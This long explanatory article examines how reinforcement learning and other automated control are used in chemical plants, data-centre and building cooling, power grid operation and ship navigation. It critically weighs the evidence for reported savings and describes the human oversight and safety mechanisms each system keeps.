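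The baseline matters as much. If operators used 100 tonnes of steam for this purpose, a well-tuned MPC controller would have used 70, and the AI uses 60, the saving is 40% against the operators but only 14% against MPC. ENEOS Materials can reasonably compare the AI with manual control, since that was its alternative after the earlier attempts failed. But Yokogawa, which sells the AI, has not shown how much effort went into those attempts. The comparison is also between two different periods, and feed and weather may have differed between them.

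Yokogawa's accounts of maintenance don't quite match either. According to the 2023 announcement, the same control model kept working after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. The later case study describes a new, more stable version that went into service in April 2022, also after a shutdown. These may be different shutdowns, but even then Chai's figure of zero model changes and tuning can apply only to the newer version.

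At Yokogawa's user conference in September 2026, Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials said the model had controlled the column for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without causing problems. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, reports his account. Four years of routine use by a customer is better evidence of reliability than the 35-day test, but it adds no support for the steam figure.

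### Several controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant

At Fadhili in Saudi Arabia, Yokogawa moved from controlling one column to controlling several linked pieces of equipment. The plant removes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from raw natural gas by washing it with amine, a liquid that absorbs them. Steam then drives out the absorbed gases so the plant can reuse the amine. Circulating too much amine wastes steam and pumping power, but circulating too little leaves the gas out of specification.

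Several FKDPP controllers, which Yokogawa calls agents, now run this process together. The company trained them on a simulator and introduced them section by section, in three phases, until they controlled the core of the process. They work through the plant's existing control system, so its safety functions remain in place. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025) reports initial results of 10% to 15% lower amine and steam use, about 5% lower power use, and fewer manual interventions.

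The supplier and its customer released these early figures in October 2025, while they were still evaluating the project in detail. Neither that report nor Cook (2025), in *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant*, gives the baseline or the length of the comparison. A cooler month or cleaner raw gas could account for part of a 10% saving. Introducing the controllers in phases was sensible because engineers could trace a problem to the section they had just changed.

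Yokogawa has since added the method to its main product, CENTUM, the control system in use at both plants. *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), a Japanese press release, announces AI control as a standard function of the new version, which went on sale on 19 November 2026. In the terms for a similar service on its smaller controllers, Yokogawa warns that training may not produce the best control model and that results depend on the equipment and the data.

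Preparing a simulator is also becoming more automatic. A Yokogawa article in PTQ's *REFINING INDIA 2025* (2025) describes software that builds a simulator from two years of plant records, trains a controller on the simulator and sends the controller to the site. This would remove much of the engineering cost. But if operators rarely moved a valve during those two years, the records contain little information about the effect of moving it.

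### From advice to control in Google's data centres

Google ran into that problem with data centre cooling, where it gave AI direct control earlier than ENEOS did. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended ways to cool data centres with less energy. Operators reviewed the recommendations and carried them out. They learned, for instance, that spreading the load over more equipment could save energy, but they complained that following the advice took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether they could get the savings without the manual work.

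*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system that replaced it. Every five minutes, software in the cloud collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use and temperature. The software ruled out combinations that violated the safety constraints and sent the data centre the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use.

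Google listed eight safety mechanisms. The AI discarded actions when its predictions about them were too uncertain, and checked the rest against limits set by the operators. The local control system, acting as a simple safety filter, checked them again before carrying them out. The system was monitored continuously for violations, and any violation automatically switched it to a neutral state. This transfer was gradual to avoid sudden changes. The cloud software and the site stayed in constant communication. Fixed rules were the backup, and operators could override the AI at any time.

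Over nine months, the improvement in energy use per unit of cooling rose from 12% to around 30%, which Google attributed to additional data. But Google measured the improvement against the site's performance before AI control, so other changes at the site could also have contributed. It had also restricted the AI to a narrow operating range for safety, which reduced the savings. The figures are eight years old and do not show how Google cools its data centres in 2026.

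### Alternate days in two commercial buildings

DeepMind and Google later worked with Trane Technologies, which makes cooling and building-control systems, to run a much better comparison. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of an RL controller on the chiller plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. A chiller plant cools the water that cools the indoor air.

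The state consisted of 50 measurements, taken every five minutes. The action was a set of 12 values, covering set points and which machines to run, and the reward was the negative of the energy used. At each step, the software generated about 100,000 permitted combinations of these values. Several separately trained neural networks predicted how much energy each combination would use and whether it would break any of 24 limits on quantities such as water temperature. The software used the spread of their predictions to measure uncertainty. If the networks predicted 6.8 °C on average with a spread of 0.3, the software would treat the result as 7.1 °C and reject the action under a 7 °C limit. From the remaining actions, it usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again allowing for uncertainty, and occasionally tried another to gather data.

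The AI and Trane's rule-based controller ran each plant on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each changeover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The AI used 13% less energy in the mixed-use building and 9% less on the campus. It stayed within the comfort and equipment limits about as often as the rule-based controller did. Engineers had tuned the rules before the trial, so the baseline was stronger than in many buildings.

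Much of the saving came in cool weather and at low load, because the controller has fewer choices when the chillers are close to full capacity. The trials took place in the milder seasons, so the saving might be smaller over a full year with a hot summer.

Luo and colleagues had no simulator and less than a year of records from the old controller. Because its fixed rules had often kept the settings constant, the neural networks at first learned to ignore the controller's actions and predict energy use from conditions such as the weather and load. The researchers wrote tests that changed one set point at a time and compared the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected. They also favored data from the AI's own operation, although each day added only about 300 examples.

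Building managers had never had to write down every limit in mathematical form, and some of their limits left no permitted action. Sensor readings drifted, then jumped back when someone recalibrated the sensors. Luo and colleagues favoured reinforcement learning (RL) partly because model predictive control needs a detailed physical model of each building. Their account suggests that RL replaced much of that modelling work with preparing data, limits and tests.

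The building system's developers describe their algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) nevertheless does not count the data-centre system as confirmed RL, rather than predictive control, because there is no public primary source. Both systems predict the results of many actions and pick the best, so the label matters less than the evidence. The survey rightly treats the building results as evidence from two live experiments rather than from a lasting rollout.

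### Reinforcement learning against MPC

Rule-based controllers are still easier to outperform than MPC. Mulayim and colleagues compared RL and MPC directly by having each control the heat pump in an occupied house in Indiana for a month. Before that, published field tests of RL in homes totaled only 43 days.

| | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saved against a constant set point | 18.1% | 20.9% |
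| 95% confidence interval | 4.4% to 30.9% | 2.6% to 38.3% |
| Comfort | Acceptable | Three complaints |
| Estimated installation work in another house | 4 days | 4 days |
| Estimated control work in another house | 5 days | 2 days |

The intervals overlap so much that the difference in energy use is not meaningful. RL also kept the house cooler, so some of its saving may have come from providing less heat. Its advantage was that it took six days of engineering time instead of nine. That advantage depends on experience, since the RL software the team first planned to use proved unworkable and needed major changes.

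Mulayim and colleagues also summarise an earlier comparison in a commercial test building, where a form of MPC saved over 50% and RL saved 48%. MPC needed more computing during operation, while RL needed more training beforehand. Many of the failures came from faults such as communication errors between the software and the building, rather than from either method.

Savings that large should be treated with caution. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) and *Adjacent Heat Transfer Effects Can Bias Savings Estimates When Controlling Only Part* (2026) are both about trials that cover only some rooms or floors. If a controller lets one floor cool down in winter, heat leaks in from the floors around it, and their heating uses more energy. The trial measures the saving but not this extra energy use. Luo and colleagues largely avoided this error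 by metering whole chiller plants.

No comparable trial has tested FKDPP against a well-tuned MPC controller on a working column. Such a trial could adapt the alternate-day method, with longer turns for processes that respond slowly, and compare steam use per tonne of product. ENEOS Materials can already switch its AI off and return to normal control, so the main obstacle would be the cost of building a well-tuned MPC controller for the comparison.

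Until somebody runs that trial, the case for RL is strongest where a model would cost too much and people still adjust valves by hand. ENEOS Materials chose its column for much the same reasons. Sakura told the conference that the company had not wanted to replace basic loops or advanced control that already worked well.

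## Power grids

An AI's mistakes are harder to recover from on a high-voltage grid than on ENEOS Materials' distillation column, where operators can switch the AI off and adjust the valves themselves. A grid stores almost no electricity, its operators can't choose which line the electricity flows down, and one failure can set off others across a wide area, as in the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal in April 2025.

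### Balance, physics and the N-1 rule

Generators have to match demand second by second. When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes from the spinning turbines, which slow down, and the frequency of the whole grid drops below its normal 50 or 60 hertz. If it drops too far, protective equipment disconnects generators to prevent damage, which makes the shortage worse.

Each line also has a limit, because an overloaded line heats up and sags towards the ground. Planning software often estimates the flow on a line with a simplified formula:

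flow = B × (θ₁ − θ₂)

B describes how easily the line carries power, and the two angles θ describe the timing of the alternating voltage at its ends. Operators can change flows only indirectly, by adjusting a power station's output or opening a switch to shift the angles across the network.

Suppose three identical lines, each able to carry 100 MW, connect a group of power stations to a city. When they carry 240 MW in total, each line carries 80 MW, which is within its limit. If one line fails, the other two must carry 120 MW each. Protective equipment then disconnects the overloaded lines, and the city loses power. The operator therefore keeps the total at or below 200 MW. This follows the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to stay within its limits after losing any one element.

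Software that reconfigures a grid has to satisfy the rule for every outage on the operator's list. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization* (Donkiewicz, Gaul and Lübbecke, 2026) reports that a national model may have several thousand nodes and hundreds of outage cases. Putting them all into a single optimisation problem can exceed the memory of an ordinary workstation.

### What already runs without a person

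Much of the fastest work on a grid has been automatic for decades. A protective relay trips a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second when its measurements indicate a fault. Governors on generators respond to frequency with a fixed rule:

extra output = rated output × (frequency drop ÷ normal frequency) ÷ R

On a 50-hertz grid, a 500 MW generator with a droop setting (R) of 0.05, a common value, adds 20 MW when the frequency falls to 49.9 hertz. Over the next few minutes, a central control system adjusts the output of selected generators to bring the frequency back to normal.

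Dispatch is slower. In many electricity markets, a program recalculates every five minutes which power stations should produce how much:

minimise c₁·g₁ + c₂·g₂ + …

subject to total output = demand, and every line within its limit

Here g is each station's output and c is its offered price. The results go out as new targets, while operators watch and can intervene.

Engineers wrote the rules and equations behind all of these systems. People still decide how to handle the problems these systems don't solve, such as a line that will overload in an hour. The newer question is whether to let learned systems make those decisions too.

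### Relieving one overloaded line

In a simple example, two wind farms each send 150 MW to the same substation, and two lines carry the power from there to a city. The first line has half the reactance (opposition to alternating current) of the second, so it carries two-thirds of the power, or 200 MW, while the second carries 100 MW. Each line can carry only 180 MW, so the first is overloaded.

The operator can order redispatch, changing how much power stations produce. Cutting the wind farms by 30 MW and starting 30 MW of generation near the city brings the first line down to 180 MW. If the exchange costs €100 per megawatt-hour, it costs €3,000 an hour.

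Switching is cheaper. The substation's lines and generators connect to two conductors called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins the two busbars. The operator connects the first wind farm and the first line to one busbar, connects the second wind farm and the second line to the other, and opens the coupler. Each line now carries 150 MW, and no power station has changed its output.

The split has a drawback under the N-1 rule. If the first line fails, the first wind farm has no route to the city, and the grid loses 150 MW. With the busbars joined, the same failure would have pushed 300 MW onto a line built for 180 MW. A real substation usually has more connections, but the operator still has to check each new arrangement against the possible outages.

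Managing grid congestion in Germany cost €3.3 billion in 2023 and €2.9 billion in 2024, according to Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut (2026) in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*. German law gives priority to cheap network measures such as switching. Yet Donkiewicz and colleagues report that people often work out the switching by hand, while software optimises redispatch and the settings of certain transformers.

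### Why the options multiply

Each of the four connections in the example can go on either busbar, which gives 2⁴ = 16 arrangements. Swapping the names of the busbars makes no electrical difference, so only eight are distinct. A substation with n connections has 2ⁿ⁻¹ distinct arrangements, so one with ten connections has 512. Together, ten such substations have about 10²⁷ possible combinations.

Many of the possible actions on a power grid are useless or unsafe, but identifying them takes calculation. The 14-substation network that researchers use as a small test case has 405 possible single actions, or 203 without duplicates, according to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026). A larger test network with 118 substations and 186 lines has more than 70,000 for substation switching alone, according to *Think Twice, Act Once* (2025). A controller planning three of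 these switching actions in a row would face over 300 trillion possible sequences.

### The French operator's competitions

In 2019, RTE, which runs France's transmission grid, launched a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network to attract AI researchers to this problem. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the late-2020 competition, which had more than 300 participants. Each test covered a simulated week in five-minute steps, or 2,016 decisions. The AI could switch lines, rearrange substations and change generation. Lines that stayed overloaded too long disconnected automatically, and the run ended if any customer lost supply.

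An AI that did no better than leaving the grid alone scored 0 for the week. Finishing the week earned 80, and cutting operating costs could raise the score to 100. An immediate blackout scored −100. The final score was the average over 24 weeks that the contestants had not seen.

In the first of two tracks, a programmed opponent cut heavily loaded lines at random times. The second varied the share of renewable power, including to levels for which contestants had no exact examples. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both, scoring 59.26 in the first and 51.06 in the second. No contestant earned any of the 20 points available for saving money, and there were nine weeks in the first track and seven in the second that no contestant completed.

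Baidu's team first used simple expert systems to reduce the options to 1,000 actions. It then used an evolutionary method to train a neural network to rank them. The method tries random changes to the network's parameters and favours those that keep the grid running longer. This training added about ten points in the last days of the competition. The software made the final choice by simulating the network's top-ranked actions. Every other top-ten entry also simulated candidate actions before choosing one.

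Machine learning added less than one might infer from the winning scores. The runner-up on the renewables track scored 49.32 with an expert system that simulated an ordered list of 200 switching actions. Marot and colleagues acknowledge that this result limits how much value can be attributed to machine learning.

The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes how the organisers changed the task from year to year.

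| Competition | What was new | A leading method |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 substations, switching only | RL that started by imitating good actions |
| Spring 2020 | 36 substations and planned maintenance | RL with a neural network built around the grid's connections |
| Late 2020 | Line attacks, or changing shares of renewables | Evolutionary training, then simulation of the best candidates |
| 2021 | Alarms to a human operator | A learned policy with expert rules and emergency actions |
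| 2022 | 40% renewable power, under 3% fossil fuel | Tree search, with a separate redispatch optimiser |
| 2023 | The 2022 task again | Imitation and RL, with a redispatch optimiser |

The 2021 competition tested whether an AI could detect when it needed help. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) describes a scoring system in which the alarm counted for 30% and operating cost for the rest. An AI earned points by warning of a failure early enough and in the right part of the grid. The competition limited how often the AI could interrupt people, so that it couldn't protect its score by raising the alarm constantly.

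Tree search, the winning method in 2022, simulates an action, then possible next actions, and spends most of its computing time on the promising branches. The second- and third-place entries did not use learning. The second-place entry was a brute-force search for switching actions. The third-place team picked 1,000 line-switching actions at random, combined them with redispatch, and at each step chose the one that most reduced the highest line loading.

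### Results since the competitions

A greedy rule, which simulates all the available actions and takes the one that leaves the lowest peak loading, remains competitive with learned systems. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) reports that one version averaged 37.9 on the 2022 test, against 37.1 to 41.8 for earlier learned systems. The difference is modest, given that scores varied by three or four points between sets of runs.

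Van der Sar and colleagues got a similar result when they combined the best techniques from their survey. On the 14-substation network, their improved system completed 94% of test runs, up from 78.6% for their basic version, but it still did worse than the greedy rule. When an opponent cut lines, the improved system completed no runs and lasted less than 9% of the steps on average. They suspect the opponent was too harsh, since losing certain lines can leave this small network almost impossible to operate.

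In August 2026, Zetto and colleagues used tree search to come much closer to mastering the small network. Their controller kept it running for 98.43% of the steps on average, compared with 91.8% for a strong RL system without tree search and 10.5% for doing nothing. They got the best results with the simplest reward, which depended only on whether the grid kept running. A version that searched without guidance from a learned policy still reached about 90%, which suggests that much of the performance came from simulating ahead.

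The test used the network from 2019, before the competitions added line attacks. An average of 98.43% also means losing about 10 hours and 35 minutes of operation per four-week run. The score is impressive for a benchmark, but that much lost operation would be far too much for a country's electricity supply.

The simulator leaves out much of a control-room operator's job. It automatically manages voltage and the balance between generation and demand, and by default it allows each substation only two busbars. The AI sees the complete state of the grid and can test an action on an accurate copy before using it. Without an opponent, the basic task doesn't enforce the N-1 rule. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) adds the requirement that operators can audit a recommendation, which a benchmark score doesn't measure.

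### Switching software in the planning office

The switching software that operators are now evaluating mostly searches for an answer when a problem arises, rather than following a trained policy. Westerbeck and colleagues built one such system at Elia Group, whose companies run grids in Belgium and Germany. Its genetic algorithm randomly changes possible grid configurations and keeps a varied set of good ones. Graphics processors check tens of thousands of candidates a second with the simplified flow equations, and a slower, more accurate calculation then tests the best of them before the operators see any.

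The software excludes an arrangement if an outage would cut off part of the grid, so it would reject the two-wind-farm split described above. It doesn't check short-circuit currents or dynamic stability, which depends on how the grid behaves in the seconds after a disturbance. Operators have to run those checks themselves if a proposal needs them.

German planners typically spend about 45 minutes on switching options, and Belgian planners try to finish in under 30. The Elia software loads a grid, searches for options and checks the results in less than 15 minutes, so that people have time to review them. As of May 2026, planners at two European grid operators were testing the software.

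Donkiewicz and colleagues used an exact method in a project with all four German transmission operators. The method solves a main problem to select the switching and redispatch, then a subproblem to test that selection against each outage. If a line would overload, it adds a constraint to the main problem and solves it again. On 130 artificial cases with one switching action allowed, the full method cut solution time by 88% compared with a basic version.

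The project also produced proposals for real German grids. Researchers presented seven to the operators, and all passed a first assessment and a more accurate power-flow check. That is encouraging, but the researchers had chosen which proposals to present, and passing these checks doesn't show that a proposal would improve a day's operation.

*Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) used data from the Dutch grid operator TenneT to plan switching for a whole day. Its exact method finds every plan that can't be improved on one objective, such as line loading, without doing worse on another, such as the number of switching actions. An operator can then choose among these plans. The method is guaranteed to find them all only within the permitted grid arrangements and a simplified model of power flow.

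### Emergencies that leave no time to ask

Planners have time to review a switching proposal for the next day, but not an action needed within a second or two. After a fault on a hot day, for instance, air-conditioner motors may stall and draw so much current that the local voltage stays low. Disconnecting some customers lets the voltage recover. Conventional relays do this at fixed voltages and after fixed delays, so they may disconnect too many or too few customers, depending on the situation.

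Researchers at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) and their collaborators tried reinforcement learning for emergency control in *Adaptive power system emergency control using deep reinforcement learning* (Huang and colleagues, 2019). They trained one controller to disconnect load when voltage was low and another to apply an electrical brake to a generator that was speeding up after a fault. Both did well on small simulated grids, including a standard 39-node network.

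An RL controller suits this task because, once trained, it can respond almost instantly. A bad decision, however, would disconnect customers before anyone could stop it. The simulations show that the method can work on the faults the researchers modelled, but a real grid will also have bad measurements and combinations of faults that nobody simulated.

### Batteries and home devices

At the edge of the grid, software already makes many commercial decisions without a person approving each one. A large battery earns money by charging when electricity is cheap and selling when it is expensive. If the current price is €90 per megawatt-hour and the software forecasts a 20% chance of €400 and an 80% chance of €60 in the next hour, the expected later price is 0.2 × 400 + 0.8 × 60 = €128, so the software keeps the energy. It also has to allow for losses, wear and any promise to keep power in reserve.

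The software turns this calculation into bids, and the market's dispatch program selects which to accept. In Australia's main electricity market, this happens every five minutes. Tesla sells bidding software called Autobidder, which owners have used on large batteries, including the 150 MW Hornsdale battery in South Australia. People choose the trading strategy and limits, but the software makes the individual bids.

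The share of possible revenue a battery captures is a fairer measure of its bidding software than revenue alone, because volatile prices raise revenue even when bidding is mediocre. This share is the battery's revenue divided by what it could have earned with perfect knowledge of future prices. A battery that earned €70,000 in a week when perfect bidding would have earned €100,000 captured 70%.

Companies also combine thousands of home batteries, car chargers and thermostats into virtual power plants. In a test on the evening of 29 July 2025, more than 100,000 home batteries in California supplied an average of about 535 MW over two hours, as much as a sizeable power station, according to the consultancy Brattle. The test showed that a fleet can deliver power when called on, but the organisers had arranged it in advance, so it provides little evidence of how well software would decide when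 to use the batteries.

Owners accept this kind of automation partly because a mistake by one battery usually costs only money, and the grid operator can get the missing power elsewhere. Mistakes are harder to cover when many batteries use the same forecast. If 100,000 home batteries all start charging at 5 kW when the price falls, demand rises by 500 MW. Operators can reduce the jump by staggering start times and limiting how fast the fleet changes its output.

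### How far grid operators want to go

Operators of large grids generally describe AI as help for their staff. PJM coordinates the grid across 13 US states and Washington, DC. After PJM's first summit on AI, its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), wrote in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*: "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid." Khan added that operators' discretion mattered more than ever. The uses Khan listed include planning outages, improving forecasts, checking the condition of transformers and training operators.

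The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, takes a similar position. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes real-time recommendations that would help operators decide faster. RTE's competitions had a comparable aim, although their AIs acted alone in the simulator. Marot and colleagues said they envisaged assistants for operators rather than a fully autonomous system.

Under the Genesis Mission, a national programme for AI in science, the US Department of Energy aims to make grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster and to improve cost and reliability by up to 10%. The projects announced so far are mostly about planning and advice. KJZZ's *ASU researchers to lead team that wants to build AI* (2026) describes one, led by Arizona State University, that would assess stresses such as extreme weather and offer solutions to operators.

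A larger, $14.2 million project aims to simulate a billion grid scenarios in 24 hours. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* presents it mainly as a way to plan for new sources of demand. Its partners include several utilities and New York's grid operator.

*Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that control relying on people and conventional optimisation can't cope with the growing complexity of grids. GE Vernova's *AI Enters the Power Grid Control Room* describes traditional grid management as overwhelmed and recommends more automation. GE Vernova sells grid software, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the pressures it lists, including variable supply and large numbers of small generators, are real.

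The German and Dutch studies weaken the claim about optimisation, since both found exact solutions to switching problems that people had mostly handled from experience. The claim about people depends on how often new decisions are needed. A planner with 45 minutes can examine a few proposals for the next day, but could not examine a new set as carefully every five minutes.

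## Ships that navigate themselves

The officers of two ships approaching head-on may have 10 or 15 minutes to avoid a collision, while a grid planner may have 45 minutes to check a switching proposal. Neither crew knows for certain what the other will do, and software that steers a ship has to work under the same uncertainty.

### Advice, assistance, remote control and autonomy

Shipping companies and their suppliers use the word "autonomous" for products that take over very different decisions. Route and fuel software only recommends a course and speed, which the navigator can ignore. The Japanese shipping company NYK chose such a system for a new car carrier. According to NYK's *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program* (2026), a dedicated radar measures the waves, and software simulates the ship's motion and proposes the course and speed that would reduce it most.

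With assisted steering, the software steers the ship while an officer on the bridge supervises. Under remote control, a person ashore makes the decisions and sends them over a data link. In *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, Krogness gives the example of Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre craft that maps and inspects the seabed with nobody aboard. In autonomous operation, the software makes the decisions itself, usually within an operational envelope.

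For these products too, evidence of fuel savings needs to be separated from evidence of collision avoidance. Avikus, a subsidiary of the South Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai, sells a navigation system called HiNAS Control. The classification society ABS (2025) certified the company's method for estimating how much fuel the system saves. That certificate can help a shipowner work out the payback, but it doesn't cover how well the system avoids other ships.

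### From radar echo to rudder

A navigation system usually combines three sources of information about traffic. Radar measures the distance and direction of objects, even in darkness and fog, but small boats return weak echoes that waves can hide. *Collision between US Coast Guard Cutter Winslow Griesser and Center-console Boat Desakata* (2023), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, lists the difficulty of detecting small boats by radar as one of the safety issues. Cameras can show what an object is, but glare and fog obscure their view. Ships also broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS), but many small craft don't carry it.

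The News International's *First electric autonomous cargo ship launched in Norway* describes how the system has to detect that something is there, recognise it as a kayak, and then decide what to do about it. All three steps are hard when the object is a kayak. A large ship can warn a kayak but often can't manoeuvre around it.

The software then merges the readings into tracks, one for each vessel. Suppose radar puts a ship 6.1 nautical miles away and an AIS report puts one at 6.0 miles in the same direction. The software first decides whether both readings come from the same ship. If so, it averages them and gives more weight to the more accurate one. With typical errors of 0.1 miles for radar and 0.05 for AIS, the AIS reading gets four times the weight, and the estimate is 6.02 miles. Repeating this every few seconds also gives the ship's course and speed. A wrong match is dangerous because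 it can merge two boats into one track and leave the second without its own.

The next step is to calculate how close each vessel will come. Let r be the other ship's position relative to one's own, and v its velocity relative to one's own:

time to closest approach = −(r · v) ÷ (v · v)

distance at closest approach = |r + v × time|

The dot means multiplying the matching parts of the two vectors and adding the results. Suppose another ship is 6 nautical miles ahead and 0.5 miles to the right, and the two ships approach on opposite courses at 15 knots each. Then r is (0.5, 6) and v is (0, −30), with the sideways part first. The product r · v is −180 and v · v is 900, so the time is 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes. By then the ships have closed the 6 miles between them, and the other ship passes 0.5 miles to the right.

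Designers set the limits for what counts as a collision risk, such as two ships being due to pass within 1 mile of each other in less than 15 minutes. If an encounter falls within those limits, the software has to work out which of the international collision regulations (COLREGs) applies. When two powered ships meet head-on, both turn to starboard (right) and pass with their left sides facing. When their paths cross, the ship that has the other on its starboard side gives way, and the other holds its course and speed. An overtaking ship keeps clear. Different rules apply in fog, when the ships can't see each other.

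A typical planner then generates many possible courses and speeds and projects each one forward alongside the tracks of the other vessels. It discards those that lead into shallow water, pass too close to another vessel or break a rule, and picks the one that uses the least time and fuel. It plans again as new readings arrive, much as a model predictive controller does.

The autopilot, a basic feedback loop, moves the rudder to hold the chosen heading. A loaded ship responds slowly to the rudder and may need several miles to stop, so the planner also needs a model of its own ship's motion. The system NYK installs on its car carrier handles every step, from image recognition and radar analysis to automatic manoeuvring, and the crew can switch to manual steering immediately.

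### Guessing what the other ship will do

The closest-approach formulas assume that both ships hold their course and speed. In the example, the other ship is half a mile to the right, so the software might calculate that the ships will pass safely and keep the first ship on course. An officer on the other ship might see a head-on meeting and turn to starboard, as the rules require, towards the first ship's path.

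| Own ship | Other ship | Distance at closest approach |
|---|---|---|
| Holds course | Holds course | 0.5 nautical miles |
| Holds course | Turns 5° right | 0.24 nautical miles |
| Holds course | Turns 10° right | Under 50 metres |
| Turns 30° right | Turns 30° right | 2.6 nautical miles |
| Turns 30° left | Turns 30° right | 0.5 nautical miles |

In the table, the ships turn at once and then go straight. A 10° turn by a ship that is following the rules almost causes a collision, because the first ship read the situation differently. Turning left to widen the gap doesn't help either, because the other ship's turn cancels the effect.

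In this case, COLREGs require an officer who is in any doubt to treat the meeting as head-on, but they don't define doubt in degrees or miles. They also require action in ample time and with regard to good seamanship, and they allow a ship to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. Programmers have to turn this into numbers. For example, a ship that should hold its course may act once it becomes apparent that the other isn't giving way. If the software waits too long, the remaining options may be poor, and if it acts too early, it may turn the ship into the path of another that was about to give way.

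Ships' officers can also wrongly predict what other vessels will do. On 25 April 2024, the crude oil tanker Apache collided with the trawler Serinah in the Firth of Clyde in Scotland. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch found that the tanker should have given way, but that its master and officer of the watch expected the trawler to turn, as others had before. A model trained on records of past traffic could learn the same pattern, and would then predict most trawlers' movements correctly but be wrong about one that did not turn.

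### What is in service, and who is aboard

The ships that attract the most attention still have people on them. The one uncrewed vessel in this table is under remote control.

| Ship or system | What the software does | People aboard | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yara Birkeland | Designed to sail itself on short coastal routes | Bridge crew | In service, with some work moved ashore |
| Four MEGURI2040 ships | Steers and avoids traffic in approved conditions | Crew who can take over | All certified by March |
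| HiNAS Control | Steers and avoids traffic under supervision | Normal bridge watch | Over 100 retrofits ordered |
| Polaris ore carrier | Would navigate in open ocean | Crew, but the bridge empty at times | Concept study |
| Reach Remote 1 | Supports control from shore | Nobody | In use for seabed work |

Yara Birkeland is an electric container ship that the Norwegian fertiliser company Yara developed with the technology company Kongsberg. gCaptain reported that the original plan was to sail with a crew in 2018, by remote control in 2019 and fully autonomously in 2020. A later plan was to start commercial service with a crew in 2022 and to test the ship for two years before certification. Its routes are short, about 7 and 30 nautical miles, and gCaptain reported that they all lie within 12 miles of the coast. Kongsberg says the crew has fallen from five to three and will fall to two when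 the technician moves ashore.

In a February 2026 trial, one technician at an onshore centre supervised Yara Birkeland and two smaller cargo vessels, Marit and Therese. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that bridge crews were still aboard. The project moves the chief engineer's work ashore, so the trial doesn't show that one person can navigate three ships. In July, Marit still carried two people while its operator waited for final approval to sail without them.

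Japan has gone further in certifying ships. The Nippon Foundation, a private charity, launched the MEGURI2040 programme in 2020 to address a shortage of crew and reduce accidents. The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) reports that all four ships in its second stage have passed government inspection:

- Olympia Dream Seto, a ferry for 500 passengers that serves an island in the busy Seto Inland Sea
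- Genbu, a new 135-metre container ship that sails between Kobe and Tokyo
- Hokuren Maru No. 2, a 174-metre ship for wheeled cargo, on a 1,600-kilometre round trip through fog and fishing grounds
- Mikage, a small container ship of Japan's most common type, which sails between Kobe and Nagoya

The Nippon Foundation describes the ships as "Level 4", a term borrowed from self-driving cars, meaning that they can sail without human intervention in certain areas under certain conditions. Its *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026) goes further and calls their operations "crewless", which is misleading. Satoru Kuwahara, the programme's director, says in an interview on NYK's website that the bridge can be empty but people remain on the ship. They step in when traffic is dense or the system becomes unstable, and the designers never intended the system to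 run without intervention all year round.

Each ship has to pass two inspections. After the first, people must still take part in every task the navigation system performs. After the second, the crew may use the system without its developers present. A certificate permits a crew to use the system but doesn't show how often they do. According to Science Japan, when the ferry entered service in December 2025, its operator planned to wait until the crew knew the autonomous functions better before making full use of them.

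Avikus's HiNAS Control is the most widely sold of these systems. MarineLink's *Landmark Contract Inked on Autonomous Nav* (2026) reports that the South Korean carrier HMM ordered it for 40 ships, which took Avikus past 100 systems for existing large merchant ships. Avikus (2026) says another South Korean line, KMTC, will have the system on 14 ships. HiNAS Control detects vessels, plans around them and steers, but Avikus calls it a navigation support system, and MarineLink labels it only "Level 2". Although the software acts in closed loop, it is assisted steering because the officer stays on watch.

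In June 2026, Avikus, its parent HD Hyundai, ABS and the South Korean company Polaris Shipping agreed to study the next step, a bridge that is unmanned for part of a voyage. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes a design for a 325,000-tonne ore carrier that spends much of its time in open ocean. The bridge would be unmanned only in open ocean and in low-risk conditions. Polaris will use data from its ships, including how fast crews respond, to set the limits of those conditions. Avikus will define the navigation system, HD Hyundai will identify changes to the ship, and ABS will review the safety of the concept. The agreement covers a study and a technical publication but does not commit the companies to putting such a ship into service.

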